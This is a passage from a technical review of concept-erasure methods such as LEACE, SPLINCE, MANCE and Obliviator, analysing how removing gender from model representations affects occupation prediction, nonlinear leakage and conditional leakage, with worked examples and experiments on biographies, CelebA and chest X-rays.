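For LLaMA 7B, LEACE raises the loss by 1.04 bits and SAL by 2.55. At the first layer, the two methods remove the same directions, since the cross-covariance alone determines both kernels, but they differ in where they put the edited vectors. SAL projects orthogonally, ignores correlations between coordinates, and has no constant term to restore the average vector. The next layer therefore receives vectors further from those it was trained to process, and the differences build up from layer to layer. The extra 1.51 bits thus come mainly from this distortion. The researchers conclude that with SAL alone they would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech.

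LEACE may also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one. Predicting tokens by frequency doesn't require information about the part of speech of anything in the context, so a model that lacked only this information should be able to do at least that well. All seven models do worse than this frequency baseline after SAL, as do three of the four Pythia models after LEACE. In those cases, at least some of the loss must come from layers processing unfamiliar inputs badly.

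The random control cannot rule this out for the other models. In LLaMA 7B, it removes fewer than twenty of 4,096 dimensions, and those removed hold on average less than half a percent of the variance. The directions that distinguish nouns from verbs probably hold much more, so removing them would move the vectors further. A closer control would remove directions that hold as much variance as the part-of-speech ones but do not predict the label.

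Distortion can also mislead researchers about where a model uses a concept. When the same team erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, LEACE had a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 6.

### SPLINCE adds a second constraint

LEACE keeps the edited vectors close to the originals in general, but gives no special protection to occupation. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE to do so. The name stands for Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation. If Z is the label to erase and W the label to keep, the method looks for a matrix P that meets two conditions:

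P Cov(X, Z) = 0 and P Cov(X, W) = Cov(X, W).

SPLINCE uses the matrix that moves the representations least among all those that meet two conditions. The first is linear guardedness, as before. The second is that the covariance between the representations and occupation stays the same, so the average vector of every occupation does not change.

The second condition preserves the whole covariance vector, including its direction. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the vector's size would be a weaker requirement. An eraser could then keep nurses as far from everyone else as before but along a different axis, and a frozen classifier that relies on the old axis would no longer identify them.

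When both labels have two values, the formula resembles the one for LEACE. Let δ again be the difference between the average vectors of women and men, η the difference between those of nurses and everyone else, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix. Then

SPLINCE(x) = x − s(x) δ, with s(x) = gᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / gᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

where g = δ − cη and c = δᵀΣ⁻¹η / ηᵀΣ⁻¹η.

LEACE and SPLINCE both move each point along δ. LEACE moves it in proportion to a linear prediction of gender, while SPLINCE first subtracts the part of that prediction that covaries with occupation. s(x) is then zero for both the average nurse and the average person in the other job, so neither average moves.

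No linear map can satisfy both conditions if some direction has to be both removed and preserved. With two binary labels, this happens when δ and η are parallel, as when a representation encodes gender only through occupation. With labels that take more values, it happens when a nonzero combination of the vectors to remove equals a combination of the vectors to keep.

Directions estimated from a sample rarely coincide exactly in 768 dimensions, so the formula usually returns an answer even when the true directions do coincide. The denominator gᵀΣ⁻¹δ is then close to zero and mostly sampling error, which makes the edit very large. A user should check the denominator before trusting the result.

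### The two-axis example with SPLINCE

In the earlier example, δ points along (0.6, 1), and the difference between the two occupations points along (1, 0.6). SPLINCE must map the first direction to zero and leave the second unchanged. In two dimensions, these two conditions fully determine the edit, and every edited vector lies on the line through (1, 0.6).

| | Original | Mean projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
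|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses, occupation axis | 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Male nurses, occupation axis | 1 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 2.50 |
| Average nurse, occupation axis | 1 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Mean squared distance moved | 0 | 1.78 | 1.67 | 3.25 |
| Accuracy of the best retrained classifier | 98.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |

SPLINCE keeps the average nurse at 1 by placing male nurses at 2.5 to offset female nurses at 0.63. All three erasers leave the same score, w − 0.6z, and differ only in how they scale and tilt it, so SPLINCE doesn't improve accuracy or recover any occupation information that LEACE destroyed. Gender also remains readable among nurses, because SPLINCE's conditions don't constrain differences within an occupation.

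SPLINCE can still help a classifier that can't adjust freely. Suppose a frozen classifier labels people as nurses if they are above 0.5 on the occupation axis. Ignoring noise, it misses all the female nurses after LEACE and none after SPLINCE. A regularised classifier benefits because the points are further apart after SPLINCE. It can produce the same scores with weights half as large as after LEACE, so a penalty on squared weights is about a quarter as large.

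These benefits require more distortion as the correlation rises, and strongly correlated data is also where collateral removal is worst. For a correlation r, SPLINCE places female nurses at 1/(1 + r) and male nurses at 1/(1 − r), which is 0.53 and 10 at r = 0.9. At that correlation, SPLINCE moves the points by a mean squared distance of 32, compared with 2.1 for LEACE. To keep an average unchanged, it moves the few people who go against the correlation far outside the range of the original data.

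### Tests on biographies and WinoBias

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on *Bias in Bios*, where it removed gender with less damage to occupation prediction than the other erasers. SPLINCE, LEACE and full-rank SAL all remove the same directions, so by the equal-kernel theorem, an unregularised linear classifier retrained after each of them would perform identically. Any difference in accuracy must come from a frozen classifier, regularisation, or training that stopped before reaching the optimum. SPLINCE is therefore useful to someone who has to keep an existing classifier, but someone who can train a new one can get the same accuracy after LEACE by turning regularisation off, provided there is enough data to do without it.

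SPLINCE also outperformed the other methods on WinoBias, which tests whether language models rely on stereotypes to resolve pronouns. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation and refers to one of them with a pronoun. Half the sentences match the stereotype, and half go against it. A model that relies on stereotypes does well on the first half and badly on the second, but a model that has lost the relevant information about occupations may do badly on both.

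### How SPLINCE can amplify the attribute it keeps

A language model needs some gender information. "Grandmother" implies "she" by definition, while "nurse" suggests it only by stereotype. A user may therefore want to erase the stereotype and keep the factual signal, which is harder than the usual problem because the attribute to keep is itself a form of gender. In this case, SPLINCE may strengthen the factual signal rather than just keep it.

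The two-axis example shows how this can happen. For a frozen reader that uses only the occupation axis, a nurse and someone of the same gender in the other job are 2 apart before erasure. The distance becomes 1.47 after mean projection (the binary version of SAL), 1.82 after LEACE and 3.13 after SPLINCE. If preservation means staying close to the original behaviour, LEACE does better than SPLINCE here, since 1.82 is much closer to 2.

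After any of these erasures, being a woman lowers the occupation score. Most nurses are women, so this lowers the average score for nurses. SPLINCE has to keep that average fixed, and can do so only by increasing the effect of occupation. The same could happen in a language model if factual and stereotypical gender are positively correlated in the data used to fit the eraser, and a stronger correlation should make the increase larger.

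Whether the rise is harmful depends on the purpose. Someone who wants correct pronouns after "grandmother" may welcome a stronger factual signal. But the rise would be a serious flaw in an experiment like amnesic probing, which tests how a model behaves without one piece of information, because SPLINCE would have removed that piece while amplifying another.

### Distortion and unprotected attributes

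SPLINCE can distort representations more than LEACE does, as the two-axis example shows, but never less, because LEACE already makes the smallest edit that achieves guardedness and SPLINCE must also meet a second condition. The extra distortion probably matters more in a model's middle layers than at its last layer. An eraser at the last layer is followed only by a linear output step, for which averages and covariances are a good summary. Vectors edited in a middle layer still pass through several nonlinear layers, which may respond badly to an input like the male nurse at 2.5 even if the average nurse has not moved.

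SPLINCE also protects only the labels the user supplies. If a biography's vector also records the subject's seniority or country, the edit may change a frozen reader's predictions of these, and a test of occupation accuracy would not detect it. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in models such as CLIP, which represent images and text in a common space. Projecting out a concept reduces bias for that concept but can strengthen biased shortcuts involving concepts nobody considered. The paper proposes rotating the vectors instead, because in practice one can't list every possible bias in advance. For the same reason, users can't give SPLINCE a complete list of attributes to keep. Each added label also further limits where SPLINCE can move the vectors, and makes it more likely that a direction to be preserved nearly coincides with the one to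 be erased.

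## What remains of the erased attribute for nonlinear and multiclass readers

LEACE, mean projection and SPLINCE all give women's and men's biographies the same average vector. Two groups with the same average can still differ in how widely their members spread around it, or in how two coordinates vary together. A nonlinear reader can use such differences to tell the groups apart.

### Same average, different spread

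Suppose one coordinate has a normal distribution around zero for both women and men, with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 2 for men. Every linear score built from it has the same average in both groups, so the coordinate linearly guards gender. But a value far from zero probably belongs to a man. If there are as many women as men, the best rule is to guess "man" whenever the absolute value exceeds 1.36, which is right 66% of the time. With ten independent coordinates of this kind, a reader can add up the ten squares and be right 93% of the time.

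Even a small neural network can apply the rule for one coordinate. A typical hidden unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. If one unit receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|, which the next layer can compare with a threshold. LEACE does not prevent this, because it applies the same linear map to both groups. A difference between the two groups' covariance matrices remains after the map unless every part of that difference involves the removed direction.

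In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much of the leakage comes from unequal spread. They took vectors from the middle layer of 13 language models and erased three concepts in turn: gender in biographies, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the safety of a response. After LEACE, they also removed the two directions in which the groups' covariances differed most. The table shows how well a newly trained network with 128 hidden units could then predict each concept, averaged over the models.

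| Erased concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After also removing two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

Unequal spread in two directions accounts for nearly all the leakage about sycophancy but only about a quarter of the leakage about gender. The rest must come from further directions or from more complicated differences between the groups. The leakage also depends heavily on the model. After LEACE, the network predicted gender no better than always guessing the majority class for one Gemma model, but with 88.9% accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B.

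### Early evidence from word vectors

In the original INLP experiments, 35 rounds on GloVe vectors reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one nonlinear classifier may succeed where another fails.

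In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two older methods of removing gender from word vectors. The first projects out a direction based on pairs such as "he" and "she". The second trains the vectors so that gender collects in the last coordinate, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations and clustered them into two groups. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words after the first method and 85.6% after the second. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words identified the associations of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy after the first method and 96.53% after the second. Neither method equalises the group averages, so a linear classifier could probably have recovered some of this information too.

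Gonen and Goldberg's other test needs no classifier. After the edit, "nurse" is no longer closer to openly feminine words than to masculine ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For a list of professions, they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally been associated with men. The correlation between this count and the profession's original association fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 with the first method, and from 0.820 to 0.792 with the second. INLP lowered it only from 0.852 to 0.734, although it broke up the two clusters almost completely.

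It is hard to say how much of this is gender information. "Chemist" may keep its male-associated neighbours because they are other scientific words. An eraser that moved "chemist" away from them would destroy some of the vector's information about the occupation. The neighbour test therefore counts some useful information as leakage. Gonen and Goldberg's concern is still reasonable, because a classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to score one such neighbourhood above another without using any gendered words.

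### What a predicted occupation reveals

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* shows that a classifier with a linear last layer can still use linearly guarded gender, contrary to the fairness argument for INLP. The last layer computes a linear score for each class, but picking the class with the highest score is a nonlinear step.

With only two classes, the argument mostly holds. Suppose a classifier labels a person "surgeon" if its score is above zero and "nurse" otherwise. Someone who sees only the label can guess the same gender for everyone, guess "woman" for nurses and "man" for surgeons, or do the reverse. The last two strategies are linear threshold rules on the erased vector, so the label cannot predict gender better than the best linear threshold rule.

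The paper's theorem expresses this in terms of V-information, for predictors that output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. If the erased vectors carry less than ε of V-information about gender for such predictors, so does the predicted class. A second result uses accuracy instead. If there are as many women as men and no linear rule predicts gender with accuracy more than ε above 50%, the classifier's rates of predicting "surgeon" for women and for men differ by at most 2ε. For example, if the best linear rule for gender is right 52% of the time, the rates differ by at most four percentage points, whatever the share of women in each of the two occupations.

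Both results require a limit on accuracy that LEACE does not guarantee. In the two-axis example, guesses of gender from the predicted occupation are still correct 60.4% of the time after LEACE.

With more classes, the predicted class can reveal gender completely. Suppose the erased vectors form four equally large clusters, one for each occupation.

| Occupation | Gender | Position | Weights for this class |
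|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Women | (1, 1) | α(1, 1) |
| Surgeon | Men | (−1, 1) | α(−1, 1) |
| Dietitian | Women | (−1, −1) | α(−1, −1) |
| Software engineer | Men | (1, −1) | α(1, −1) |

Women and men both average (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. The groups also have the same spread along each axis. The only difference is that the two coordinates have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men.

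A nurse at (1, 1) gets a score of 2α for "nurse", 0 for "surgeon", −2α for "dietitian" and 0 for "software engineer". With α = 3, the softmax function turns these scores into a 99.5% probability for "nurse". The other three occupations work the same way. Guessing "woman" for predicted nurses and dietitians and "man" for the others is then right every time. This second step is linear too, since it only gives each predicted class a positive or negative weight.

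The general theorem covers any representation that flat boundaries can divide into regions, each containing people of only one gender. Even if the representation is linearly guarded, for any η above zero there is a multiclass linear classifier whose predicted class carries more than 1 − η bits of information about gender. An evenly split binary attribute contains one bit in total. In the proof, each region's weights are the sum of vectors perpendicular to the boundaries, each pointing towards that region's side. When all the weights are multiplied by α, the correct region's probability approaches one as α grows.

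Linear guardedness does not rule out inferring gender from an occupation classifier's predictions. In the four-cluster example, an ordinary occupation classifier reveals everyone's gender because everyone in an occupation has the same gender. In *Bias in Bios*, a perfect classifier for all 28 occupations would let someone guess gender correctly 62.7% of the time, the same as if they knew each person's true occupation.

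Researchers used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, then trained softmax classifiers to make the predicted class as informative about gender as possible. With four to eight classes, these classifiers recovered almost all of the gender information. The classes did not correspond to occupations, and each classifier was in effect a network with four to eight hidden units. The researchers tested ordinary occupation classifiers only on 15 pairs of occupations, and those predictions revealed much less about gender. We don't know how much a normal 28-way occupation classifier would reveal about gender beyond what occupation itself reveals.

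### Erasers aimed at every reader

To stop all readers from recovering gender, an eraser has to give women's and men's vectors the same distribution, not just the same average. The erased vectors are then statistically independent of gender.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which is still a linear projection but removes many more dimensions than LEACE. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and gradient descent searches for the projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups, a distance between distributions that is zero only if they are identical. A stronger version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first, because gradient descent alone does not fully equalise the two groups' averages.

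Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replace the projection with a series of small neural networks. Their criterion, HSIC, adds up squared covariances between gender and a large family of smooth functions of the vector, not just its coordinates, and it is zero only if the vector and gender are independent. Each round of Obliviator has two steps:

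1. It trains a network to lower the HSIC between its output and gender, while keeping the HSIC with the original vector high. If occupation labels are available, it also keeps the HSIC with occupation high.
2. It selects functions of this output that have zero covariance with gender and are strongly related to the information it should keep. These become the input to the next round.

MANCE trains a network to predict gender and finds, for each biography, the direction in which a small change to its vector would most affect the prediction. It then moves the vector in that direction, keeping only the part of the move that lies along the main directions in which the nearest unedited vectors vary. This assumes that natural vectors lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension, and that leaving this surface damages other information. Each move is at most a tenth of the average distance to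 those neighbours. MANCE repeats this for 60 rounds and retrains the gender network every eight. A variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions of most unequal covariance.

The newest method, from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), trains an encoder to produce the erased vector and a decoder to reconstruct the original from that vector and the gender label. Because the decoder gets gender separately, the erased vector doesn't have to contain it, and an HSIC penalty reduces any dependence on gender that remains. Simai and colleagues prove that if everything else in the original vector is independent of gender, perfect reconstruction and perfect independence of the erased vector from gender would together preserve all of it. That assumption is false when gender and occupation are correlated, and they acknowledge that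 perfect erasure and perfect preservation are then incompatible. In their simulations, small departures from the assumption did only a little harm. On *Bias in Bios*, the method keeps more occupation accuracy than Obliviator at the same leakage, even when only Obliviator has the occupation labels.

### What independence costs occupation

If the erased vectors are independent of gender, so are the predictions of any occupation classifier that uses them, and this limits the classifier's accuracy. In *Bias in Bios*, guessing gender from people's true occupations is right 62.7% of the time. Applying the same rule to predicted occupations is right at most 53.7% of the time, because the predictions contain no information about gender. The two guesses can differ only for people whose occupation the classifier gets wrong, so the classifier must be wrong for at least 9% of people.

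In the two-axis example, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 70%, compared with 80.2% after LEACE. In *Bias in Bios*, the ceiling is 91%. BERT's occupation accuracy was only about 80% before erasure, so the correlation between the labels does not by itself require any loss. Yet Saillenfest and Lemberger measured large losses. Their comparison includes FaRM and KRaM, two older erasers that train deeper networks.

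| Eraser | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | – | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | – | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Even the best compromise, which keeps 150 dimensions, lowers occupation accuracy by 14.5 points. Part of that loss may come from discarding 618 dimensions, as it did with INLP. The loss was much smaller when FaRM and KRaM erased race from tweets balanced for race and sentiment. Race accuracy fell from 88.0% to 53.7%, but sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. One likely reason is that race and sentiment were uncorrelated in these tweets. Another is that predicting sentiment requires only one distinction, while predicting 28 occupations requires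 many.

LEOPARD can also stop earlier, when fairness matters more than secrecy. With 350 dimensions, it reduced the root mean square TPR gap by a third, from 0.156 to 0.104, but occupation accuracy fell from 79.5% to 72.7%. That is a large loss compared with LEACE with a refitted classifier, which reduced the gap by a fifth and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Akbari and colleagues tracked the loss of occupation information throughout erasure, not just at the end points. Obliviator brought several nonlinear classifiers down to chance on gender, while the best competing method left 8 points of leakage on frozen BERT vectors and 14 on vectors from a BERT trained to predict occupation. Obliviator lost less occupation information when it had the occupation labels and when the vectors came from newer models. With occupation labels and vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, occupation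 accuracy fell only mildly by the time gender was at chance. Akbari and colleagues conclude that much of the trade-off comes from how a particular model stores the two attributes, not from their correlation in the world. The 91% ceiling is compatible with this.

Akbari and colleagues repeated the INLP experiment on race and sentiment in tweets, and Obliviator still lost more sentiment accuracy as the correlation between the two rose. They attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC, but the limit that the correlation itself places on accuracy may be a simpler explanation. At a ratio of 0.8, guessing race from sentiment is right 80% of the time, so sentiment predictions that are independent of race can be right at most 70% of the time, even with a perfect estimate of HSIC.

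### Comparing erasers at equal damage

Avitan and colleagues measure leakage as the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus that of always guessing the majority class, and they treat a difference of at most half a point as chance. Comparing erasers by leakage alone is misleading, because an eraser that destroys all information has no leakage. Avitan and colleagues therefore choose a control attribute for each erased concept, such as occupation for gender, and allow the accuracy of predicting that attribute to fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. For an eraser that works in rounds, they report the round with the least leakage among those within the limit.

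Across 39 combinations of 13 language models and three concepts, LEACE left 18.3 to 18.6 points of leakage, depending on how much damage was allowed. With up to five points of damage allowed, INLP left 13.7 points of leakage, Obliviator left 4.0, and MANCE++ left none on average, though MANCE++ exceeded the damage limit in one combination. Gender, with occupation as the control, was the hardest concept to erase. Under the five-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance for gender on 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did not reach it on any. Under a one-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance on three models.

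MANCE++ lowered occupation accuracy by only 1.4 points on average at the five-point budget, compared with LEOPARD's 14.5. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Avitan and colleagues trained their probes on 7,200 examples, while Saillenfest and Lemberger had about 260,000 biographies, and a probe with more data can find fainter traces of gender. Avitan and colleagues also selected the best round using the same test data they report, which gives an eraser with 60 rounds many opportunities to land near chance by luck, whereas LEACE has only one. MANCE++ probably does leak less than LEACE to nonlinear readers, since a gap of 18 points is too large to be luck, but its average of zero is likely optimistic.

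Without its restriction to local directions, and with steps of similar size, MANCE++ left about 10 points of leakage at the five-point budget and stayed within that budget in only 32 of the 39 combinations. This version also lacked the separate limit on each vector's movement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the local directions.

The most direct evidence on correlated attributes comes from CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels. Avitan and colleagues erased each label in turn from the vectors of CLIP, an image model. They measured the damage separately on the five labels most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated labels include "wearing lipstick", "heavy makeup" and "no beard". The table shows how many of the 40 attributes each method could edit without exceeding the budget.

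| Damage allowed | Controls | LEACE | Obliviator | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Least correlated | 39 | 15 | 39 |
| 1 point | Most correlated | 20 | 2 | 19 |
| 3 points | Least correlated | 40 | 29 | 40 |
| 3 points | Most correlated | 37 | 15 | 34 |

The same edits damage correlated labels much more often. LEACE kept damage within one point for 39 attributes when the controls were the least correlated labels, but for only 20 when they were the most correlated. The effects are small and were measured on 300 test images per attribute, so individual results near the limit are unreliable, but the pattern holds for all three methods. LEACE and MANCE++ have similar counts, but LEACE leaves more of the erased attribute behind. At three points of damage to the most correlated labels, average leakage was 6.2 points for LEACE and 2.6 for MANCE++.

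The budget covers only the listed control attributes, as Avitan and colleagues acknowledge. MANCE's local restriction is meant to protect unlisted attributes too, but the experiments cannot show whether it does.

### Limits on perfect erasure

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues asked how much information any eraser could keep while removing a concept completely. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), they show that if the erased vector X′ is independent of gender Z, then

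I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z).

The left side is the number of bits of information that X′ retains about the original vector X. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the person's gender is known. It equals the total information in X minus what X reveals about gender, which is at most one bit. By this measure, perfect erasure could preserve almost all the information in X, since a biography's vector contains far more than one bit.

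The result assumes a finite set of possible vectors, each belonging to only one gender. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give an eraser that reaches the limit when women's and men's vectors have the same list of probabilities, in any order. It pairs each woman's vector with a man's vector of equal probability and gives both the same output. When the lists differ, their method can still remove gender completely, but it loses more information. Using it in practice requires estimating these probabilities from a sample, which is difficult in hundreds of dimensions.

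An eraser that keeps the most total information can also remove all the information about occupation. In the two-axis example without noise, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. The lists of job probabilities for women and men match apart from order, so an eraser can reach the limit by giving output A to female nurses and men in the other job, and output B to everyone else. Since 80% of each gender gets A, the output is independent of gender, and it keeps 0.72 bits, the maximum. But half the people with each output are nurses, so the output contains no information about occupation.

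Another eraser could output each person's occupation, except that it labels a random 75% of the men in the other job as nurses. Then 80% of women and 80% of men get the output "nurse". This keeps only 0.40 bits in total, but it gives the correct occupation for 70% of people, the ceiling calculated above. The first edit is therefore better for keeping as much information as possible, and the second is better for predicting occupation.

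A similar conflict arises in image generators. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves that if a model has entangled a concept with neighbouring ones, no method can make it unlearn that concept perfectly without affecting the others.

The second eraser is also far from fair. Its outputs are independent of gender, but it gets every woman's occupation right and only 40% of the men's. Because all its errors are on men, anyone who knows that a person works in the other job can infer from the output "nurse" that the person is a man. He et al. prove that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable whenever gender and occupation are correlated and the output retains information about occupation.

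## Guarding an attribute overall and within each occupation

In the two-axis example, LEACE gives women and men the same average score, but female nurses average 0.4 and male nurses 1.6. Given one female and one male nurse, someone can therefore use the score to guess which is the man. With noise of 0.5 on each axis, the man has the higher score 93% of the time. The gap is the same in the other job. The overall averages are equal only because more of the women are nurses, and nurses have higher scores.

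If gender and occupation are correlated, no eraser can make the average representations of women and men equal both overall and within each occupation without also removing linear information about occupation.

### Imputation and conditional leakage

One of the two ways to infer gender from an erased biography is to work out the person's occupation and guess from that. This is *imputation*, the statistical term for filling in missing values from known ones. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, applied the term to attacks that use a trained model to guess a sensitive attribute of people in its training data. They found that earlier attacks of this kind did no better than guessing from the same people's other attributes without the model. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, call what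 the task label itself reveals *fundamental leakage*, because anyone allowed to learn the label can learn that too.

He and colleagues measure inference by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random woman above a random man, with ties counted as half. Let π₁ be the share of women who are nurses, π₀ the share of men who are, and β = π₁ − π₀. A ranking by occupation alone is right when the woman is a nurse and the man is not, wrong in the reverse case, and tied otherwise. Its AUROC is therefore 1/2 + β/2, or 1/2 + |β|/2 if the ranking is reversed when β is negative. This is the *imputation ceiling*, which is 0.8 in the two-axis example.

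The attacker's other way to infer gender is to use differences between women and men in the same occupation. This is called conditional leakage. To measure it, He and colleagues calculate the AUROC within each occupation and average the results, weighting each occupation by its number of woman–man pairs. A value of 0.5 means the attacker learned nothing about gender beyond what can be inferred from occupation.

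A representation has no conditional leakage if it is independent of gender *given occupation*. Neither this condition nor independence from gender overall implies the other. For example, a representation containing only a person's occupation would be independent of gender given occupation, but not independent of gender overall if more women than men are nurses.

For the opposite case, suppose that half of all people are nurses, the rest share one other job, and half of the people in each job are women. The representation is a single bit, the exclusive or (XOR) of gender and occupation. It is 0 for female nurses and for men in the other job, and 1 for everyone else. Half of the people with each value are women, so the bit alone gives no information about gender. But if someone is known to be a nurse, the bit determines their gender. An audit that ignores occupation would find gender perfectly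 erased.

Imputation can be harmful. In one of Jayaraman and Evans's experiments on hospital records, an attacker tried to identify Hispanic patients after learning correlations from only 50 records. Of the 100 patients that imputation ranked as most likely to be Hispanic, 24% were, compared with 50% when the attacker could also inspect the internals of a trained model. The attacker had learned new correlations from the model. A recipient could also learn new correlations from released representations, so treating imputation as permitted makes most sense when the recipient already knows these correlations or is authorised to learn them.

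An eraser also cannot hide everything except the task. Stadler and colleagues prove that if no input determines its task label with certainty, any representation useful for the task reveals more about some other attribute than the label does. The more useful the representation is, the more extra information it must reveal about at least one attribute. But that attribute may be obscure, so the theorem does not rule out hiding a particular attribute, such as gender, within each occupation.

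### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

Suppose gender and occupation are correlated, so β is not zero, and an erased representation X′ linearly guards gender. Let s be a linear score of X′ whose average differs between nurses and people in the other job. He and colleagues prove by contradiction that s must also have different averages for women and men in at least one of the two jobs.

1. Suppose that women and men have the same average score within each job, g₁ for nurses and g₀ for the others.
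2. The average over all women is then g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀), and the average over all men is g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀).
3. These two averages differ by β(g₁ − g₀).
4. Guardedness makes this difference zero. Since β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀, so the score does not separate the occupations after all.

A score that depended only on occupation would be higher on average for women, because more of them are nurses. Guardedness rules out that difference, so score differences between women and men in the same occupation must offset it.

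The offset need not be the same in both jobs. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average scores of women and men in the other job, and let d₁ and d₀ be how much higher female and male nurses score than people of their own gender in that job. Guardedness then requires

m₁ − m₀ = π₀d₀ − π₁d₁.

If the two distances are equal, women and men differ by the same amount in both jobs, as in the two-axis example, where the difference is 1.2. Another guarded score could average 0 for both women and men in the other job, 1 for female nurses and 4 for male nurses. Women and men would then both average 0.8 overall, and the score would leak gender only among nurses.

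The covariance decomposition from earlier gives the same result for the whole vector. Let c₁′ and c₀′ be the covariances of X′ with gender within each job, μ₁′ and μ₀′ the jobs' mean vectors after erasure, q the share of nurses, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ the shares of women in the two jobs. Setting the total covariance to zero leaves

(1 − q)c₀′ + q c₁′ = −q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁′ − μ₀′).

If the jobs still have different means, the right side is not zero, so at least one covariance on the left is not zero. For the score in the two-axis example, both sides equal −0.192.

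This equation applies to SPLINCE, the eraser that Holstege and colleagues designed to keep the task signal. SPLINCE leaves the difference between occupations, μ₁′ − μ₀′, exactly as it was before erasure, so the right side does not shrink.

Perfect nonlinear erasure, which makes the vector independent of gender, has the same problem. The proof is similar, with probabilities in place of average scores. Let h₁ and h₀ be the probabilities that some classifier outputs "nurse" for nurses and for people in the other job, and suppose that within each job these are the same for women and men. The probability of the output "nurse" then differs between all women and all men by β(h₁ − h₀). Independence from gender makes this difference zero, so h₁ = h₀ and the output is useless for predicting occupation. So if LEOPARD, Obliviator and MANCE succeed at their goal and keep some information about occupation,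 they also have conditional leakage. He and colleagues point out that fair-classification researchers already knew this nonlinear result.

With more than two occupations, the conflict is only partial. If a score has the same average for women and men within each of 28 occupations, guardedness imposes only one equation on the 28 occupational averages. Such a score could be positive for nurses and negative for dietitians, who are both mostly women, and still have the same average for all women and all men. But a score with one average for nurses and another for everyone else cannot meet both conditions, because women are more likely than men to be nurses, so the overall averages for women and men would differ.

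If gender and occupation are uncorrelated, meaning both jobs have the same share of women, conditional leakage can be avoided, but LEACE does not prevent it. LEACE removes only one direction for a binary attribute, and gender may lie along different directions in nursing and the other job. In that case, LEACE leaves a linear gender difference in at least one job.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

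He and colleagues tested these results on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube. This gives β = 0.77 and an imputation ceiling of 0.886.

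Their main encoder was RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays that represents each image by 768 numbers. They fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained the attackers on a second group and tested them on a third. This imitates a hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes and wants to find out which other patients did. The attacker was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. To measure conditional leakage, they also gave it each patient's diagnosis.

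| What the reader predicts | AUROC before erasure | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Chest tube, over all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Chest tube, within each diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 |

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's score by 0.176 and the neural network's by only 0.021, so most of the information about pneumothorax was still in the vectors, in a form that a linear classifier could not use. Much of the information about tubes also remained. Within a diagnosis, the attacker's AUROC was 0.771, well above the 0.578 threshold that He and colleagues had set from runs with shuffled tube labels.

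Two common audits would have missed this leak. The first trains a linear probe for the erased attribute and checks that it does no better than chance. On the data used to fit LEACE, the probe scored exactly 0.5 in every run. LEACE guarantees that result, so the score doesn't show whether the erasure holds for new patients or against other kinds of probe.

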